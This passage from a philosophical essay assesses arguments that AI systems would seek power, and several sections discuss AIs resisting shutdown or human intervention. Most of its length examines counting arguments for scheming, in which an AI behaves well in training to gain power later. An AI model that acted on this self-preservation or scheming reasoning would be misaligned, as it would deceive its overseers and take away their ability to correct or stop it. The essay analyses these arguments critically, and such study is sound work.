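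This reply gives a reason to reject arbitrary lists of states, but it makes the result depend on how developers build the agent. Giving an agent a more detailed view of Dreamland could reverse what most of its possible goals favour without changing what it can do in the outside world.

The reply also doesn't clearly support treating shutdown as one state. Doing so makes sense if the agent's goal depends only on what it observes, since it observes nothing once it is off. But an agent that wants paperclips could prefer being off in a world with a million paperclips to being off in a world with none. For goals about the outside world, shutdown can lead to many different states, and the agent may be able to influence which one results by acting before it shuts down.

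A further problem is that an agent may be able to tell two states apart without caring about the difference. The permutations include goals that reward counting the forty-first sheep but not the forty-second, and give them the same weight as any others. If we think such goals are unlikely, we can give them less weight, but we are then using a view about which goals are likely. The permutations were supposed to make that unnecessary. (Thorstad also objects more generally that permuting an agent's values says little about how a real agent will behave.)

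### Turner's later view

Turner has since rejected the use of these results as evidence about AI risk. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post explaining the theorems, concluded that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any such model of a real-world task that includes a shutdown state. In a note at the top dated May 2023, Turner calls the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

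Turner's reason, which is unrelated to Dreamland, is that the theorems describe agents that choose whatever brings the most reward. Turner now considers this a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards adjust a neural network during training, which doesn't ensure that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. Counting reward functions is therefore not a way to count the goals an AI might end up with.

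The original paper already warned that trained agents are rarely optimal, that they often can't observe everything relevant to their task, and that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. We could apply the same mathematics to the goals an AI actually acquires, since the proofs don't depend on where the numbers come from. But to predict its behaviour, we would need a reason to think training is about as likely to produce one permutation of a goal as another.

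## Which convergence claims hold whatever the distribution over goals?

We can compare some options without weighing goals against each other. Suppose an AI can enter one of two rooms. In the small room, it can make paperclips or calculate digits of pi. In the large room, it can do either of these or count sand. The AI cares only about which of the three things it ends up doing. It does better in the large room if it likes counting sand best, and equally well in both rooms if it likes paperclips or pi best. Whatever its goal, it does at least as well in the large room, and we know this without knowing how common each goal is.

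This is a case of dominance, in which one option is at least as good as another under every goal. In the earlier shutdown examples, some goals favoured shutdown and others staying on, so we had to count or weigh the goals on each side. Tarsney proves both dominance results and results that depend on counting or weighing goals.

### Random agents

Tarsney models an agent that moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, which is a list of the outcomes' probabilities. We can compare two options by comparing the sets of lotteries they make available. (The agent can also pick a plan at random, so if it can get two lotteries, it can get any mixture of them.)

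A "random agent" maximises expected utility, chooses at random between equally good options, and gets its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- The distribution is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely.
- The distribution is regular. If we treat each goal as a point whose coordinates are its utilities, every region of points with a positive volume has a positive probability.
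- Goals that give every outcome the same utility have a probability of zero, because a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

The utilities don't have to be independent or evenly spread. For example, 99 per cent of the probability could go to goals for which exactly one outcome is desirable, as long as the remaining 1 per cent covers every region.

Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if, under every distribution that meets the three conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option under every such distribution, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1 under every such distribution. Strict convergence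 can still be a modest claim, since a probability of 50.1 per cent is enough.

### When one option includes another

This model allows several definitions of power. Under the simplest, inclusion, one option gives more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does and at least one more. The large room gives more power than the small one in this sense.

Proposition 1 states that power defined by inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. If a third of agents like counting sand best and the rest choose a room at random, two thirds of all agents enter the large room. If we drop the symmetry condition and suppose that hardly any agents like counting sand, the share falls towards one half but can't fall below it.

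An extra lottery never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. To show that the larger set is strictly more likely to be chosen, Tarsney proves that for any lottery missing from the smaller set, some goal ranks it above everything in that set. In our example, this could be any goal that ranks counting sand highest. A small enough change to the goal's utilities doesn't reverse the ranking, so there is a region of such goals, and regularity gives that region a positive probability.

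A more demanding relation, interiority, guarantees that every random agent gains. Suppose three outcomes each have a probability of 1/3 whatever an agent does. The agent then acquires enough influence to move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. The original lottery is now in the interior of the set of available lotteries, so the agent can move away from it in every direction. Unless the agent likes all three outcomes equally, it benefits from moving probability from its least favourite outcome to its favourite. Power defined by interiority is therefore absolutely convergent (Proposition 2).

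Neither proof uses the symmetry condition. Both results would hold even if nearly every AI wanted paperclips.

Tarsney suggests that the two relations cover several of Bostrom's convergent means, including information. An agent that must bet on a hidden coin wins half the time. If it can look at the coin first, it can win for certain, lose for certain, or ignore what it saw and still win half the time. Looking takes no lottery away, so an agent that wants to lose has as much reason to look as one that wants to win. I. J. Good similarly proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

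Resources such as money and computing power could give an agent interiority if they helped it pursue any goal at all. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, which is all that an agent that no longer exists can do.

### When one option only resembles another

Most real options don't include each other. An AI that stays on might be able to make paperclips, calculate pi or count sand, but it can't bring about the outcome in which it shut down. Tarsney therefore considers a looser relation, permuted inclusion, which lets us relabel outcomes before comparing options by the sets of lotteries they offer. If we swap the labels "shutdown" and "paperclips", the single lottery that shutdown offers becomes one that staying on offers, so staying on gives more power.

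Staying on no longer dominates shutting down, because an AI that wants to shut down does worse by staying on. The argument therefore needs the symmetry condition, under which an AI is as likely to prefer paperclips to shutdown as the reverse. Given symmetry, random agents are at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the one with less, so permuted inclusion is weakly convergent, which is the positive half of Proposition 3.

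Permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent. In Tarsney's example with three outcomes, going up leads to a single lottery, while going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery for going up becomes the first lottery for going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 should go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 should go down. These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway, so it doesn't lead more agents to go down.

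We can get strict convergence by combining relabelling with interiority. Suppose one option fixes the probabilities of three outcomes at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A second option starts from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but lets the agent move 5 percentage points from any outcome to any other. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 puts the first option's lottery in the interior of the second option's set. By Proposition 4, random agents are then more likely to choose the second option. If utilities are independent and evenly spread, about 52 per cent of agents choose it. The convergence isn't absolute, because an agent that likes only outcome 1 still chooses the first option.

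The share is above one half because of the 5 points of influence. Without them, the two options would be mirror images, and each would be best for half of goals. Adding the influence doesn't change the choice of agents that already preferred the second option, but agents that only slightly preferred the first now switch to the second. Regularity guarantees that some such agents exist.

The four relations therefore rest on different assumptions:

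| Definition of power | Grade of convergence | Conditions on the distribution that the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strict | Regularity |
| Interiority | Absolute | No agents that value all outcomes equally |
| Permuted inclusion | Weak | Symmetry |
| Permuted interiority | Strict | Symmetry and regularity |

Tarsney justifies symmetry by our ignorance of the agent's final goals, which gives us no reason to favour one outcome over another. This is the principle of indifference applied to the labels on outcomes. Like Turner and colleagues' orbit method, his argument requires a list of outcomes that we may swap. If we list the nine shutdown messages from the earlier example as separate outcomes, shutting down has more power, in the sense of permuted inclusion, than staying on.

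Thorstad gives an example of values we shouldn't treat as swappable. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have had them. Suppose we add blackmail and murder as options. Most ways of rearranging the values would then favour a crime, but adding them would hardly make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

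### Removing an outcome or boosting one

These four relations leave many pairs of options unranked. Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can both rank every pair and predict which option random agents are more likely to choose.

Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four outcomes. The agent can either remove one, which gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each, or boost one, which gives it a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The agent will either remove its least favourite outcome or boost its favourite.

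| Goal | Expected utility of removing | Expected utility of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (utilities 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants protection from the few it dislikes, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes wants a better chance of getting one of them, so neither kind of influence is simply more powerful than the other.

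For goals in general, write the four utilities in descending order as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, and boosting the best gives (3*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/6. Removing is better exactly when

*b* + *c* > *a* + *d*.

In other words, removing is better when the gap between the two lowest utilities is larger than the gap between the two highest.

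How often this happens depends on how utilities are distributed. If we draw each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, half of goals favour removing. If we square those utilities, the share falls to about 31 per cent, because squaring widens the gaps near the top of the scale relative to those near the bottom. If we subtract the squares from 1, the share rises to about 69 per cent. If we give 99 per cent of the probability to goals on which exactly one outcome is bad, the share exceeds 99 per cent. All these distributions meet Tarsney's three conditions, so the conditions don't determine which choice is more common, which is the same problem the cube factory raised.

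Tarsney considers a direct measure of power, but it does not predict random agents' choices under every distribution over goals. The measure takes the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages these over all the sets. With four outcomes there are 16 sets, counting the empty one, and the average is 31/48 for both removing and boosting. Yet random agents choose the two options equally often only under some distributions.

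### Costs

Dominance avoids this problem, but it is fragile. Suppose the door to the large room takes an hour to open. Both rooms contain paperclips, but only the small room offers them immediately. An AI that wants paperclips as soon as possible should choose the small room, and an AI that loves counting sand may still choose the large one. Whether most goals favour the large room then depends again on how common each goal is.

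Gallow makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or gathering resources would only delay the delivery. Even having more options can be a disadvantage, since choosing among them takes more thought and having more than others may cause resentment.

An agent can also have moral reasons not to acquire something useful. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with such values regards "having the money" and "having the money after robbing a bank" as different outcomes.

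Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller drawbacks in acquiring power than we do. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small assumes something about its desires. This objection applies to drawbacks that depend on what the agent cares about, but greater ability could still reduce the time a task takes or the chance of failure, which are drawbacks for a wide range of goals.

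A small risk needn't destroy dominance if the power on offer satisfies interiority. Return to the agent that faces three equally likely outcomes and could gain the ability to move 10 percentage points of probability between them. Suppose that trying to gain this ability fails with probability *p*, and that failure leaves the agent with its least favourite outcome. Set the utilities of its best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0, and call the utility of the middle one *m*. Trying is better when

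(1 − *p*) × ((1 + *m*)/3 + 0.1) > (1 + *m*)/3.

If *p* is below about 13 per cent, this is true for every value of *m*, so every agent that isn't indifferent should try. If *p* is above about 23 per cent, none should. Between these limits, the answer depends on the goal. With a 20 per cent risk, only agents with an *m* below 0.2 should try. They make up 20 per cent of agents if *m* is evenly spread, but about 45 per cent if the square root of *m* is evenly spread instead.

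Inclusion alone doesn't justify taking a risk to get more options. An AI that prefers paperclips to sand gains nothing from the large room, so it shouldn't accept any risk of a worse outcome to get in.

### Outcomes that record how they came about

Inclusion also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. If an AI can care about where it makes paperclips, then "paperclips made in the small room" is an outcome that the large room can't provide. So in Gallow's grand-world decisions, no act's lotteries can include another's.

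If the large room includes everything the small room offers under a detailed description, it still does when we merge outcomes by ignoring some details. But splitting outcomes can break this dominance, because it can separate two that we had treated as the same. A dominance claim is therefore safe only if it holds under a description that includes everything the agent could care about.

The claim about survival faces this difficulty. Tarsney says we need "a modicum of idealization" to suppose that a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. But suppose an AI blocks an attempt to switch it off and then does nothing. Its operators now know that it resisted, and they may investigate, warn other people or try again, none of which would have happened if the AI had let them switch it off. If the AI cares about any of these differences, survival doesn't include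 everything that shutdown offers.

Tarsney accepts that if agents could have strong preferences about their own actions, no means would be absolutely convergent, because some agents might hate taking the relevant action. Weak and strict convergence might survive, because when we don't know an agent's basic preferences, it seems natural to suppose it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. But this argument relies on the principle of indifference again. The original argument for inclusion worked for every goal, whereas this one works only if the two attitudes are about equally likely and equally strong.

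### Is dominance trivial?

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful to have. Cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but we shouldn't conclude from this that superintelligent robots will spend their time on either.

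Tarsney notes that Gallow's definition depends on the agent's ends, while inclusion and interiority don't. We can therefore tell which option gives more power in Tarsney's sense before we know what the agent wants. Tarsney adds that the results show more than a preference for power that requires no sacrifice, because agents may give something up or take risks to get it. The results may also be useful approximations even though gaining power always requires some sacrifice, just as Good's theorem is useful even though getting information almost always does too.

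This is a better defence of interiority than of inclusion. An agent that learns the Macarena at no cost, and can still do everything it could do before, has more power in the sense of inclusion. Gallow's joke therefore applies to Proposition 1, which shows only that some possible agents would want to dance. Learning to dance doesn't help an agent move probability from any outcome to any other, so it doesn't satisfy interiority, but hardly anything else does either. If the weaker option rules out even one outcome, the agent can't reduce that outcome's probability any further, so the relation fails. In the earlier examples where shutdown led to one certain outcome, staying on could never give the agent more power than shutdown in this sense.

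### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any agent that maximises expected utility. Slightly less power is nearly as good, because an agent that can give any outcome a probability of at least 0.99 has an expected utility of at least 0.99, on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. We can see that such a situation would be attractive without ranking it against every other by inclusion.

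However, this is about having near-absolute power, and an agent must usually take risks to get it. In the original shutdown example, even if successful resistance gave the AI absolute power, the AI should still comply whenever *v*, the utility of complying, was above 0.8. So the share of goals that favour resisting would still depend on how we spread probability over *v*.

A higher chance of success reduces the dependence on the distribution over goals but doesn't remove it. With a success rate of 99.9 per cent, only agents whose alternative is worth more than 0.999 should refuse. These agents could be very rare or very common. An agent that wants one quart of milk, and is already certain to deliver it on time, has nothing to gain from ruling the world. Tarsney allows for this, saying that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their other prospects were already very good or seeking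 power had very large drawbacks.

Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, because an agent that seizes power can't then bring about a history in which it never did so. And in a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope for near-absolute power, seeking power might be very risky and rule out things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. We could then infer much less from convergence about what agents will do.

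An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power is likely to reduce another's, but that claim needs a separate argument.

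### The cost of being overruled

Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives an argument about human control that is meant to work without any distribution over goals. The possibility that people will switch an AI off or change its goal reduces how much of that goal it can expect to achieve. Suppose an AI would fully achieve its goal if nobody intervened, but only half of it if somebody did. If the chance of intervention is 10 per cent, the AI can expect to achieve 95 per cent of its goal, and if the chance falls to 2 per cent, it can expect to achieve 99 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the goal involves paperclips or digits of pi, so Clark argues that Gallow's objections about how to spread probability over desires don't apply.

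This is right for the goals that the argument covers, but it doesn't cover all goals. Achieving the goal must take time, and the AI must need to keep running with the same goal until it is done. Human welfare can't be part of the goal. The AI must also believe that its overseers will never correct its mistakes or teach it anything useful about its goal. Finally, we have to compare situations that differ only in how likely people are to intervene, while the AI's resources and the damage an intervention would do stay the same. Under these conditions, Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", or almost true by definition.

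The argument therefore shows dominance within a restricted class of goals and agents. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its errors may want them to keep the power to intervene, and an AI that can set its task in motion and then stop may not mind being switched off. To conclude that most goals favour less human control, we would have to weigh the goals inside the class against those outside it. Clark doesn't claim to have done this, and treats how many real systems meet the conditions as an empirical question.

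Even within the class, we learn only the direction of the effect, not its size. Clark acknowledges that hardware failure also lowers an AI's expected success whatever its goal, and that human control could lower it by a negligible amount. If people have little reason to overrule a well-behaved AI, it would gain almost nothing by making them less likely to do so, and any method that significantly set back its goal wouldn't be worth using.

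## Does the argument that most goals lead to scheming rest on indifference?

An AI that would lose out if people changed its goals has a reason to behave well whenever they are checking. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Developers train a neural network by making many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes changes that improve the network's score, or reward. The reward depends on the AI's behaviour, not its motives. If developers reward helpful answers, an AI that wants to be helpful will do well. An AI that wants to make paperclips, calculate pi or count sand will do equally well if it understands that it is in training and expects helpful answers to protect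 its goal and win it more freedom later. So if behaving well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead an AI to do it.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith's strict counting argument compares numbers of goals. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can get it with almost any long-term goal. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

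Carlsmith sets out this argument without endorsing it. He recognises that we can't treat all goals as equally likely without knowing more about which networks training tends to produce. He prefers a "hazy" counting argument with a weaker conclusion. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some further reason to think that training won't produce a schemer. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled", but he finds it more convincing than the strict version, and he thinks some form of counting lies behind most other arguments for expecting scheming.

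Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for an AI that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and learned through ordinary training methods on long, realistic tasks. He bases this figure partly on the hazy argument and partly on how training might reach a schemer's goal step by step. He also sees reasons for doubt, since good behaviour might not stop SGD from changing the AI's goal, and the extra planning might hurt its performance. He warns that comparing numbers of goals can mislead if it neglects how strongly training selects among them.

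### The overfitting parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on the AI Optimists blog. They applied the same reasoning to overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but fails on new ones, and showed that it leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalises must give the right answers to new examples, but one that overfits can give any answers. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce one.

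People once reasoned like this. A popular 2006 textbook on machine learning pointed out that infinitely many complicated curves pass through any set of data points, and that almost all of them predict badly elsewhere. Before deep learning, many researchers assumed that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit.

Belrose and Pope apply the parody to a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any of the sums to each pair, so the number of possible functions is

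19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 1.10 × 10^(430,100,828).

The training set had 992 problems. A function that gets all of these right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008 pairs, so about 2.75 × 10^(430,096,561) functions fit the training set.

If we picked one of these functions at random, it would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given new problem right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions with more than 50 per cent accuracy on new problems was too small for standard software to compute. We can still estimate its logarithm, which puts the share at roughly 1 in 10^(185,000,000) if we test the functions on all the remaining pairs. Yet the network that Caballero and colleagues trained did generalise to new problems.

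The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad. Belrose and Pope report that, in practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers adjust the training settings to the width.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do so. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded poor performance on a second set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfectly accurate on the training data but did no better than chance on further examples not used in training. In one task where guessing would give 50 per cent, the bad networks scored below 53 per cent, while a normally trained network scored 98.5 per cent. The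 bad networks usually had parameters close to those of the good ones, but ordinary SGD still arrived at a good one.

This is strong evidence that SGD isn't equally likely to find every function that fits the training data. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a schemer needn't overfit. A capable schemer would understand new problems as well as any other AI, and solve them as long as that served its goal.

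### The appeal to indifference

Belrose and Pope think both counting arguments go wrong by applying the principle of indifference. We can't go from "more networks have this property" to "a network will probably have this property" unless we have reason to think the networks are about equally likely.

Belrose and Pope don't accept coins and dice as evidence for the principle of indifference, because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. Even with dice, the principle fails if we choose the wrong description. If we spread probability evenly over all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, we should expect it to usually end up tilted on an edge or corner, which almost never happens. If we instead spread probability evenly over the die's orientations while it is still in the air, each face gets the correct probability of one sixth, because the die is symmetrical.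 The example is therefore evidence against applying the principle to any description we like, but not against Huemer's version, which applies it to whatever explains the outcome. Belrose and Pope reply that Huemer's version wouldn't support the argument for scheming, since they think an AI's goals summarise its behaviour rather than explain it.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference can't justify such a low figure by itself, because if we have no way to weigh goals, we can't say whether schemers are rare or common. The low figure depends on their further claim that SGD favours kinds of network in which scheming would be difficult.

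### Counting programs instead of functions

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody fails because it counts functions, when we should count the ways of implementing them. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while many others memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But a huge number of programs produce the line, since we can take the shortest one and add comments or any other text that has no effect. Counting programs gives simple functions more weight, because they leave more of the program free to vary.

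This reverses the result in the addition example. Suppose every program is a file of 200 megabytes, large enough to hold a table of answers to all 100,000,000 problems. One kind of program contains a rule for addition and an instruction to ignore the rest of the file. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule and the instruction take up 1,000 bits. The remaining bits can be anything, so 1 in 2^(1,000) files is of this kind. Another kind looks up its answers in the full table. The training data determine 992 of the answers, and each answer takes about 14.3 bits, so about 14,200 bits have to be right. At most 1 in 2^(14,200) files is of this kind.

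Among programs that fit the training data, those with the rule therefore outnumber those with the table by more than 2^(13,000) to one. With fewer than 70 training problems, programs with the table would be more common.

Hubinger still relies on the principle of indifference. He explains that the standard way to derive such weights is to treat each bit of a program as equally likely to be 0 or 1. This spreads probability evenly over bits but very unevenly over functions, just as an even spread over the side lengths of cubes produces an uneven spread over their volumes.

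The implication for scheming is less clear. Suppose that making an AI want to be helpful takes 300 bits. A schemer doesn't need those bits, because its goal can be almost anything, but it needs extra code to work out that it is in training and what its developers want. If this code takes 200 bits, schemers outnumber helpful AIs by 2^(100) to one. If it takes 400 bits, helpful AIs outnumber schemers by the same factor. Schemers have an enormous number of possible goals in both cases, so the number of goals doesn't determine which kind of AI is more common.

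In his simple model, Hubinger assumed that only one goal other than a schemer's would earn high enough reward. A reader pointed out that many such goals might, such as wanting any of the things that almost always go along with reward. Hubinger agreed, and said he had chosen the simplest model that would show how to count correctly.

Belrose objected that deep learning doesn't search through programs of different lengths. SGD adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings, but that we don't yet understand them well enough to do so effectively. Belrose replied that "more parameter settings produce schemers" is then an empirical claim that could easily be false. This seems right. Hubinger's point explains why the parody fails, but we would need to know much more about neural networks to turn it into an argument that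 schemers are common.

### Counting and simplicity

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the strict counting argument as an argument about simplicity, often without making clear what they mean by the word. Steven Byrnes, in a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, called the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". The list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". We can also put this in terms of simplicity, because "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter string and reads whatever random letters come next, those letters become its goal.

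There are 26¹¹, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, strings of eleven letters, so if they are all equally likely, the probability of "helpfulness" is 1 in 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Multiplying together the 1 in 26 chances of getting each letter right gives the same number. Byrnes therefore thinks that counting, done properly, favours simple functions and doesn't imply that networks will overfit.

Byrnes also argued that we can't rule out strange goals by looking for the simplest goal that fits the training data, because every goal fits it. A random function will almost certainly get the training problems wrong, but a sufficiently capable AI with a random goal will get them right, since that is the best way to pursue its goal later.

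This assumes that the AI can already plan and deceive. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, so if training tends to produce fast programs, that would be some evidence against scheming, though perhaps very little. Byrnes also agrees that counting goals provides negligible evidence of danger if there are other reasons to think that an AI won't scheme. One reviewer gave Belrose and Pope's post a score of 9 for drawing attention to the parallel with overfitting, but lowered it to 1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

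The figure of 1 in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ comes from spelling goals in English letters, and a neural network doesn't store its goals that way. Carlsmith points out that any sufficiently advanced AI needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, whether or not it is a schemer. If the AI already has a concept of helpfulness, training only has to connect that concept to its motives, which might take very little information. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of a schemer's extra planning would outweigh the benefit of its simpler goal.

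Belrose and Pope had tried to parody the simplicity argument too. In their parody, an overfitting network might seem simpler than one that generalises, because it could do something very simple on new problems, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith answered that it isn't simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different rule for everything else.

### What overfitting should have taught us

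Carlsmith was glad that people were questioning the argument, but he didn't think the parody refuted the hazy version. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would put a "hefty" probability on Bob having eaten Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf the week before, although the city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith didn't think this mistake should change our minds much about the restaurant.

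Someone who knew the philosophical problems with indifference but nothing about machine learning shouldn't have been confident that SGD wouldn't overfit. They could reasonably have given overfitting a substantial probability, even though it turned out not to happen. So the fact that networks generalise doesn't show that it is unreasonable to give scheming a substantial probability now.

The restaurant example is persuasive partly because restaurants close if nobody eats there, so the presence of 1,000 Chinese restaurants is evidence that people in the city like Chinese food. We have no similar reason to think that training is more likely to produce a kind of goal just because we can describe many versions of it. The probability of Chinese food also depends on the partition. It is about 91 per cent if we treat the restaurants as equally likely, but 33 per cent if we treat the three cuisines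 as equally likely. Carlsmith avoids choosing between these figures by saying only "hefty".

Carlsmith allows that the success of deep learning might be evidence against scheming in another way, by showing that SGD favours networks with some property that schemers lack. But someone would have to identify the property. If the property is behaving similarly in training and afterwards, a schemer arguably has it, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If the property is simplicity, schemers might have more of it than other AIs. Carlsmith thinks such evidence about SGD would matter much more than the philosophical merits of counting, and that enough of it could outweigh the hazy argument.

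He also asked what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems wrong to be confident that Mortimer Snodgrass is the one. Nobody made the residents equally likely to be murderers, the way people make the faces of a die equally likely to come up, but most of us would still spread our suspicions widely. Belrose and Pope don't explain why this is reasonable. The example differs from the case of goals, though, because we have no list of goals like the list of residents.

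### Does counting do any work?

If simpler goals get more weight, it is unclear why the number of goals matters. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes raised this problem by comparing a lottery with a biased coin. Your lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance of winning. But suppose the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all the possible values for its chance of heads are wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The number of wrong values doesn't matter because the evidence makes most of them extremely improbable.

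Another participant replied that we can still count possibilities if we weight each one by its probability. They argued that under every reasonable measure, most of the weight goes to goals that differ from what people want. That could be true, but it depends on the weights and not on how many goals there are. If we split one goal into a thousand versions, each with a thousandth of the original weight, the total would stay the same.

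Listing possible goals is also not enough to support the claim. The first participant described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places in only a couple of per cent of training episodes, the AI learned to collect it, although astronomically many other rules would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes answers that scheming is far beyond an AI of this kind. The experiment is therefore evidence about how simple agents generalise, but not about what an AI would do if it understood that it was in training.

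### The argument since 2025

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why an AI might end up pursuing something its developers never trained it to pursue. Its short answer is that "there are many ways to perform well in training". For example, an AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. It would most likely acquire many such preferences, and nobody could tell what it would pursue if it became much smarter.

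The argument also applies to AIs that don't scheme. The barn painter doesn't have to deceive anyone, because its preferences lead it to paint the barn anyway. But Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning to explain why friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their claim that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would have bad results if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

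Barnett and colleagues compare this to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or planning to poison everyone. Perhaps most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous, but without specific evidence of a plot, we shouldn't believe in one. The comparison shows that we don't normally judge motives by counting them. However, we trust coworkers because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. Barnett and colleagues think people's daily experience with AIs provides similar evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because developers trained these AIs to seem friendly.

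In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the book's case to the creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work. But evolution keeps and modifies what works rather than drawing proteins at random, and working proteins often resemble each other. The proteins we use to see red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent similar. Gyges argues that developers likewise start from existing AIs and human data instead of drawing minds at random.

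Gyges also criticises an older argument that if we can specify minds with a million bits, any claim that some mind has a given property has 2^(1,000,000) chances to be true. This argument helps to show that dangerous minds are possible, but not how likely we are to build one. According to Gyges, the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of sets of goals.

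That goes too far. The way something comes about can make it improbable, and Yudkowsky and Soares do describe how an AI would get its goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, they argue that training builds an AI's motives out of shallow rules of thumb, which will lead a more capable AI towards something strange. If this is right, we have a reason other than counting to expect unintended goals. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions this account, partly because AIs begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing. Even if an AI's goals are hard to predict, it takes a further argument to show that they will almost certainly be bad.

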